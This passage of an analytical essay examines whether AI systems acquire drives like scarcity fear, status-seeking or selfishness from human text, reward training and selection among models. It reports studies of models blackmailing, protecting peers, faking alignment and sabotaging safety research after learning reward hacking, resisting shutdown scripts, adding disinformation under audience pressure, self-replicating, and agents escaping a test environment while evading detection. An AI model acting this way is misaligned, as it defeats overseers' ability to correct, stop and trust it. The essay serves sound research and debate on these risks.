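Researchers can test the role-play explanation by changing the story and keeping the task the same. In the simulated world, calling the situation a game reduced attacks by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reduction in the first two is consistent with role-play, but also with a real survival instinct, because a person who has one also behaves differently in a game, where nobody actually dies. A better test would keep the stakes the same and change only the style, for example by describing the same shortage as a thriller, a biology lesson and a warehouse report.

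*Peer Preservation in LLMs* comes closer to this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, while keeping the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, the rates did not differ significantly between humans and AI peers. So the models were probably not showing the special loyalty to other machines that a story about an AI uprising would suggest. Either loyalty to colleagues or a broad idea of harm would explain the result.

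The test could still have missed a moderate difference. With 50 runs in each condition, as in the main replication, and rates near 50%, a difference has to be about 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Another problem with testing is that models may recognise the test. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the scenario above because it was too aware of being evaluated. A rate of zero may therefore mean that the model lacks the tendency, or only that it recognised the test.

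### Changing the text a model learns from

If a trait comes from text, changing the text should change the trait. Training a model on a description of a character can be enough to make the model behave like that character. Marks and colleagues describe a small experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had not trained it on any examples of German replies.

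In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

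This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models from different companies, because those models differ in many ways at once. It also means that stories about dangerous AI may help make AI dangerous, and that developers can act to reduce that risk. Because new models also learn from text about older ones, a habit of today's chatbots could pass to later systems.

But Tice and colleagues varied the training text about AI, not the text about people, and they measured misaligned behaviour in general rather than greed or fear. To test a human motive with the same method, researchers could pretrain several models on text with different amounts of rivalry in it and compare how they behave when given a rival. Removing rivalry completely would be much harder, because it appears in novels, history, sports reports and office emails. A model trained without it would also be worse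 at predicting what people do.

The replication of the peer study tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of post-training. Its total rate of peer protection across four types of behaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but it moved its peers' parameters less often and more often behaved well only when it thought someone was watching. Training that removes one sign of a motive may therefore leave the motive in place. The researchers could not test the model before post-training because it could not yet use the necessary tools, so they do not know whether the behaviour came from pretraining.

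### Appetite, status and scarcity

Of the three human traits, scarcity behaviour has the most evidence. Some models attack when energy runs out, and one example from inside Claude hints at something similar. During a long programming session, Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, and its "desperate" vector became more active while its "happy" vector became less active. This is a single example, and a limited budget is a real obstacle to finishing a task. These results show responses to an existing shortage, not a lasting fear of shortage in a system that has plenty.

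The evidence for appetite is much weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues think that models probably learn a concept of hunger from text, but did not study it. They say that models often express enthusiasm or frustration but rarely express bodily states outside role-play. Claude's talk of "our bodies" shows that it can slip into a human's point of view, but does not show that it wants sugar. The gambling experiments come closest to showing an appetite, but the researchers who ran them make no claim about craving.

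None of these experiments was designed to measure status-seeking. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, while formatting data into tables scored 1,374. A wish for esteem could produce that preference, but so could training to be helpful. To test which explanation is right, researchers could let a model choose between doing a job well while someone else gets the credit and doing it less well but getting the credit itself. They would also need to vary whether the credit brought the model anything else, such as more computing power.

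## What training by reward brings

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody intended, whether or not the trait first came from human text. The model only has to show the trait occasionally and tend to score higher when it does.

### How a score changes a model

In one common method, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a model writes four programs and two of them pass their tests. The algorithm makes every token in the successful programs slightly more likely, including the line that solved the problem and any joke in the comments, and every token in the failed programs slightly less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the effect on jokes cancels out if they are equally common in successful and failed programs, but the model will learn to joke if they are more common in successful ones.

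According to *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

where R(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. The formula describes what the algorithm searches for, and the model that comes out of the search may want something else or nothing at all.

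A brother and sister can get the same praise for washing their hands and learn different things from it. She may still wash hers as an adult when nobody is watching, while he may wash his only when a parent is in earshot, because he learned to seek praise. To tell them apart, someone would have to see what each does when no praise is on offer.

A language model usually does not see its score, so it can learn to write tidy code without representing the score. It can also learn to work out how a task will be scored and aim for that, which is closer to wanting the score. Either way, it can score highly during training.

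### What an appetite requires

Hunger is different, because the value of food depends on the state of the body. Most theories of reinforcement learning leave this out, according to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, add it by giving each quantity the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, an ideal level called a set point. They define drive as the body's distance from its set points:

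D(H) = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that control how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome that changes the body's state by K is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only quantity and its set point is 10. If n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal has 4 units of energy, and each meal adds 3.

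| Meal | Energy before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |

The animal should stop after two meals. An agent that simply earned 3 points per meal would have no reason to stop.

The agent also has to discount future rewards. Without discounting, it regains on the way back to the set point all the reward it lost by moving away, so it could starve for days without reducing its total reward, as long as it ended up full. Discounting makes it worth returning to the set point quickly.

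Animals also have to estimate what food or water will do for them before they have digested it. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water got a new key. Those that received water in the mouth switched to the new key and pecked less as their thirst faded. Those that received the same amount directly in the stomach never switched, although water in the stomach also reduces thirst. So even in animals, the signal that strengthens a behaviour can differ from the need that the behaviour serves.

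A language model that gets a point for each correct answer has no appetite, because it has no quantity that runs down and must be restored to a certain level. The thousandth point counts as much as the first. Engineers could build an appetite, for example by rewarding a robot for keeping its battery near a certain level, but ordinary training by reward does not produce one.

### From bad code to bad advice

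Training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the clearest case, emergent misalignment, in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

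This differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on the subject was not the cause. Some misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though for code the share had to reach three-quarters.

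All of these models learned from written examples. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers. This model also became broadly misaligned, especially in a version without safety training. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the reward strengthened something the model had already learned.

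They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. In their reasoning, some of the models trained with the bad grader mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

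This fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which training on bad advice would strengthen a character who gives it, along with that character's other traits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

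The effect can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well. A motive that disappears so easily looks more like a role the model was playing than a drive. However, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, and the models misbehaved again when a prompt resembled their earlier training.

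These studies provide little evidence about ambition. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a desire for more power.

### Why some models change and others do not

Researchers have since found emergent misalignment in many models, but its strength varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the subject of the training. They scored each change as

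Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, half the largest rise possible. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size.

The extreme results are hard to interpret. Ministral-3-14B also lost more than six percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of it unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance may explain some of the differences.

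The results also depend on which questions are asked. The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to eight questions that many earlier studies had used, but the longer test showed a rise in discrimination. Among pairs of models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour in the longer test. We therefore can't tell which traits a model has acquired just from knowing that it has become "misaligned".

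Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that the training strengthens tendencies already in the model.

### When cheating earns the reward

Although developers rarely reward bad advice on purpose, they often reward a model for cheating by accident. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests because it contains a list of the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that large models can exploit a flawed score more widely than earlier systems because they can reason about how they are being evaluated.

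In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Wang and colleagues had found a milder effect. In their study, a model that learned to cheat scored zero on the main test of misalignment but deceived people and undermined oversight more often.

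Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did.

One scenario in their evaluation comes close to testing ambition. A trading assistant learns that its company will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and the assistant can invent a violation. But this scenario was one of ten measures in the overall score, so a higher score does not establish that reward made the models ambitious.

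When Jose and Stastny added a statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but they ended up about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. The models seem to have kept permitted cheating separate from their other behaviour, much as a boxer who hits people in the ring does not usually become violent outside it. The same reward for the same behaviour can therefore produce different tendencies, depending on the context. This remedy is not fully reliable, since Golechha and colleagues, whom Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

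Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same lesson in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then endorsed this view and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, the model became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores only one time in 126. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. A model's statements about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how later rewards will change it.

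### Models that resist shutdown

Reward for finishing tasks might also explain why some models in the tests Marshall discussed interfered with a shutdown script and went on solving maths problems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the most comprehensive of these tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports their results for 13 models. A model counted as resisting if it answered questions that came after the planned shutdown.

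The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were told in the user's message to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

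Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted, a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, with no clear priority between the two. With clearer instructions that included how to comply, three models no longer resisted at all, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a better system.

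A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, got similar results with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions like DeepMind's. A test this small could miss a rare behaviour, since a model that resisted 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

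A model that obeys a clear order to shut down may still have preferred to keep running. The DeepMind team therefore also returned to the less clear instructions and moved the shutdown to the end of the task. All three models complied every time. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, so the unfinished task was probably the main cause of the earlier resistance.

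This explanation fits training by reward. A model learning to solve problems gets more reward when it works around a missing file or a broken tool, and a shutdown script is another obstacle to finishing. The model may work around the script because it calculates that it cannot finish if it is off, which would be instrumental convergence on a small scale, or it may just have a habit of removing obstacles. All these tests used finished models, so they cannot show which part of training was responsible.

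Some results remain unexplained. Grok 4 kept resisting after instructions that almost entirely stopped GPT-5 from doing so, and it was not among the three models in the DeepMind analysis. TRT World reports that Palisade saw more resistance when models learned that they would "never run again" if they shut down. If models resisted only to finish the current task, this warning should have made no difference, although its dramatic wording might have encouraged role-play. The BlueDot participant noticed that models in Palisade's tests also resisted more when the order to comply was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade says it has no robust explanation for why models sometimes resist.

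Thorstad adds that continuing the task would have caused no harm in these tests. The tests are therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if continuing would cause a disaster.

### Training for an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to status-seeking than any of these experiments. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

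Another model checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before → after | Llama before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
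| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from fewer than two posts in a hundred to fewer than five. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, its misleading pitches increased from about 23 to 27. Llama spread less disinformation on social media after training, so competition for approval does not always increase deception.

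Deception did not always help, either. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches did almost no better than the untrained model's. El and Zou checked one of the real gains with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

People who want status also learn what impresses others, and some of them exaggerate. The trained models acquired some of the same behaviour, but El and Zou tested them only on the kind of writing used in their training. A person who craves admiration looks for it at work, at parties and online. Researchers could look for something similar in the models by adapting the casino test to see whether a model given invoices to sort would stop sorting them to write something for a crowd.

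### Traits without feelings

Training by reward can make a system persistent, flattering or deceptive without any human-like feeling, as long as these tendencies raise its score. Greed, in the sense of never having enough, may be easier to produce than hunger, which needs a set point at which the agent is satisfied. But an agent may never become greedy if its training tasks end at a fixed target, because it also learns when to stop.

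Reward could also produce something like a lasting fear of scarcity. Suppose developers train an agent to run a simulated warehouse where deliveries often fail, so larger stocks earn higher scores. The agent might keep hoarding where deliveries are reliable, because training strengthened the hoarding whether or not the agent understood why it helped.

Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals kept taking a precaution after they no longer needed it. For eight days, researchers gave the animals ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The animals' bodies learned to warm up at the cue, until their temperature hardly fell. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The response faded over several days because the animals continued to learn. A model whose parameters no longer change cannot unlearn such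 a habit, although it may behave differently if someone tells it that the precaution is no longer needed.

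## What selection among AI systems brings

Selection can spread a trait among AI systems by changing which models are common, even without training that changes how any one model behaves. Suppose two finished assistants differ only in how much they flatter users, and customers prefer the more flattering one. Its developer runs more copies of it, so flattery becomes more common before anyone retrains either model. The developer then builds the next version from it, and the other developer starts to imitate it. Selection can spread a trait this way whether the trait came from human text, reward or chance.

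### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, states them in a general form:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

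These conditions can hold without genes or living things. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of web browsers. People stopped using Internet Explorer because it was slow and often failed to display pages properly. Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology. New browsers resemble the older ones that succeeded, even though browsers don't have offspring.

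AI systems also meet the conditions for selection. Developers build many different models, make new ones by modifying old ones or reusing their designs and data, and run far more copies of some than of others.

The Price equation describes how the average level of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and E is an average. The first term is the effect of selection. The second term covers changes between versions, such as when retraining makes a new model flatter users less than the old one did.

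Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose 1% of AI systems have some habit, and systems with the habit spread 2% better in each generation. The ratio of systems with it to systems without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.02 each time. The habit reaches half the population when

1.02^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232 generations

| Generation | Share with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
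| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 35% |
| 232 | 50% |
| 300 | 79% |
| 464 | 99% |

With one generation a year, reaching half would take more than two centuries. With one a day, it would take less than eight months.

Developers can stop the spread by removing enough of the systems that have the habit. If they withdraw 3% of them in each generation, the ratio of systems with the habit to those without it is multiplied by 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, and the habit becomes rarer. If they withdraw only 1%, the habit still spreads, but takes about 470 generations to reach half of the systems.

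### The argument that competition selects for selfishness

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, because lions without it would have more cubs. Animals sometimes help relatives or return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that such mechanisms would make AI systems treat people well.

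The case for the first premise rests on competition, which can make criminal or irreplaceable agents common even if nobody wants them. A company that lets AI agents work with little supervision saves money, so its rivals have to do the same or lose business. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more. An agent that a company's daily operations depend on is harder to replace than one that does a single small job, so it is likely to last longer.

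Hendrycks also cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and large language models gained abilities that their developers had not expected. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but it does not show that the newer systems are more selfish.

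People choose which AI systems to copy, but Hendrycks argues that competition limits their choices. If one company selects cautious agents and loses customers to a company with ruthless ones, the ruthless agents spread anyway. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing between artificial and natural selection in AI.

However, Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. His definition includes an AI that takes over someone's job without knowing what a human is. A mechanical loom would be selfish in the same sense. So even if no AI system ever has anything like greed, he could be right that selfish AI will spread.

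### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions. A population can be a typical case of Darwinian evolution on one dimension and a marginal case on another.

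| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by designers |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a completely new design |
| Selection | Without foresight | By people with aims of their own |

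Boudry and Friederich consider selection the most important of these. People bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Dogs varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of puppies, so they met all of Lewontin's conditions. Yet the result was the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

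The results of domestication depend on what the breeders want, so domesticated animals and AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Competition between breeders need not make their products dangerous, either. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and engineers understand it less well. Harm from AI can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. Someone whose assistant flatters her into a bad decision may still recommend the assistant to her friends.

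A selfish AI system that understood how people were selecting systems might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already be selfish, so its pretence cannot explain how selection would make it selfish. They are right about the origin of the trait, but a model could first acquire it from human text or from reward. If developers then removed only the systems that showed it openly, those that hid it would become more common. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect this to continue for many generations without developers noticing and responding.

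Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", as when a farm animal escapes and breeds on its own. Even then, they think, very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

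### Evolution without a breeder

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher took a more worried view in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

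They draw on decades of experiments with digital evolution. Boudry's response to them, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes one example, Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Over many generations, systems of this kind have produced parasites, parasites that live on other parasites, deception and arms races.

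Selection can produce parasitism without any intelligence. Copying a program takes time, so a program half as long can copy itself about twice as often. A program that loses its own copying instructions but can use a neighbour's may therefore spread faster than the neighbour. Such parasites need enough complete programs to exploit, so their spread eventually limits their numbers.

These experiments used programs far simpler than a language model, in closed environments. They show that selection can produce exploitation in software, but not how quickly it would do so in modern AI agents.

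Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The new version may also be better at improving agents. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving programming problems, so this is still breeding. He is right about the selection, but the system automates variation and inheritance. If the agents could also obtain computers and run their own copies, success on the tests would no longer decide which ones survived.

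### How much control breeders have

Müller and colleagues object that farmers mostly select for traits that do not affect how easily they can control their animals, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could reduce the advantage that lets people control them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But this example, like his earlier one about chess, provides little evidence about agents that can act outside a game. Dogs are better evidence for his side, because people bred them for docility, which directly affects how easily people can control them.

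Another objection is that nobody controls AI breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals for whatever gets past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals without a common plan. Because they wanted different things, they produced many different breeds. For the same reason, he expects a variety of AI breeders to make a single selfish type of AI less likely.

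This argument is persuasive where breeders want different things. But if most of them are paid for users' attention, they may all produce systems that are hard to stop using. Boudry compares such harmful products to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human aims rather than blind evolution. This distinction matters for prevention, because a government can change what a company profits from, but it matters less for forecasting whether the systems will be manipulative.

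Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but a million uses will produce about 100. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, a dangerous fault that a developer misses may be present in millions of copies of a model, rather than in a single dog.

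Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not know that it is deceiving anyone, but its ancestors left more offspring because the false eyes fooled birds. Boudry argues that language models, by contrast, do not depend on deceiving people to spread. He thinks a model that appears deceptive is imitating human text, and developers usually train the behaviour out.

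Boudry's claim about the models' spread seems too strong. El and Zou's models learned to exaggerate in sales pitches, and if an exaggerating model sells more, companies have a reason to use more copies of it. Boudry himself writes that market pressure has made AI systems sycophantic. The moth's feedback loop can exist in a breeder scenario, although developers can interrupt it if they notice the problem and are willing to lose sales.

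### If copies escape

Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that AI systems could escape human control. In 2025, Pan and others reported that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instruction. In 2026, Air and others reported that language models could break into other computers and copy themselves there. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that the behaviour could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

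Attempts to remove such copies could leave survivors that are harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unwanted copies are running, and one in a thousand can hide from the software that searches for them. Each search removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of those that can hide. After two searches, about 350 copies are left, and 250 of them can hide.

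Boudry accepts this argument and thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose eventually. But he expects a long arms race rather than a disaster, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not caused a catastrophe. He also expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the ones that get loose.

Most computer viruses do not evolve, so their record is less reassuring than it sounds. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they have no source of variation. An AI agent that can rewrite its own instructions does have a source of variation. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, so he and his critics disagree more about how near the danger is than about what to do.

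### Signs of a move to an ecosystem

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- The system can create copies or new instances by itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has ways to produce new variants, such as rewriting or merging its parts.
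- Rewards, sales, survival or evasion determine which variants continue.
- It has access to resources such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Many ordinary products have some of these properties, so the list is better for finding systems to watch than for showing that evolution has begun. Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model versions. Investigators could then check whether systems with a certain trait left more successors than systems without it, and whether people had chosen those successors.

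Another important measurement would be the average number of new copies each copy makes without human help. If each escaped copy makes an average of 0.9 more before someone removes it, 100 escaped copies will lead to about 1,000 in total and then die out. If the average is 1.1, the number grows by 10% each generation. A lineage that starts below 1 could become self-sustaining if a variant learned to avoid removal.

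For an AI escape to count as ecosystem selection, modified copies must also pass on their differences and spread at different rates because of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A commenter on Boudry's essay saw the agents' use of many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection as a strategy for self-preservation and replication. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

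### Traits that need little intelligence

Selection does not require an AGI. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs without understanding them. *Robot Evolution* (2021) argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. Müller and colleagues think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may matter more than the arrival of AGI.

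Persistence is probably the easiest trait for selection to produce. A program that restarts after a crash, or keeps a spare copy of itself on another computer, will outlast one that does not. Resource capture is also easy to produce, because a program that takes unused memory has room for more copies of itself. Rivalry could begin with a program that deletes other programs' files to make space. None of these programs needs a plan, or even a representation of itself.

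But selection would not always push these traits to an extreme. A program that took all of a computer's memory might crash it or attract the owner's attention. Hendrycks points out that spreading one's information does not always mean seeking power or staying alive. A worker bee dies defending the hive, and elephants evolve to be smaller where there are no predators. An AI lineage might similarly do best with small, disposable copies.

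Selection, like training by reward, could produce lasting hoarding. Where supplies often failed, lineages that kept reserves would outlive the others and pass on the habit. Dominance would evolve much more easily than prestige, the other route to status, because even a simple program can drive others away.

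## Forecasting how an artificial general intelligence would behave

Human text, reward and selection each favour some traits over others, so anyone who uses them to forecast an AGI's behaviour assumes that its emergent properties are at least partly predictable. Someone who believes these properties are wholly unpredictable cannot consistently predict that an AGI will be kind, or that it will or will not want to dominate.

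The argument that an AGI probably won't be greedy, because greed is only one of countless traits it could have, is itself a forecast, and a weak one. It assumes without giving a reason that every trait is equally likely. It also leaves out the many different causes that could make a system behave greedily, including a goal with no upper limit, a habit learned from text and a reward for hoarding.

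A better reply is that the details of an AGI's behaviour are unpredictable, but its general tendencies may be predictable. Anyone who says this has to explain why they expect one tendency rather than another, and consider the arguments for expecting the opposite.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goal. He reasons that if a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all of its decisions.

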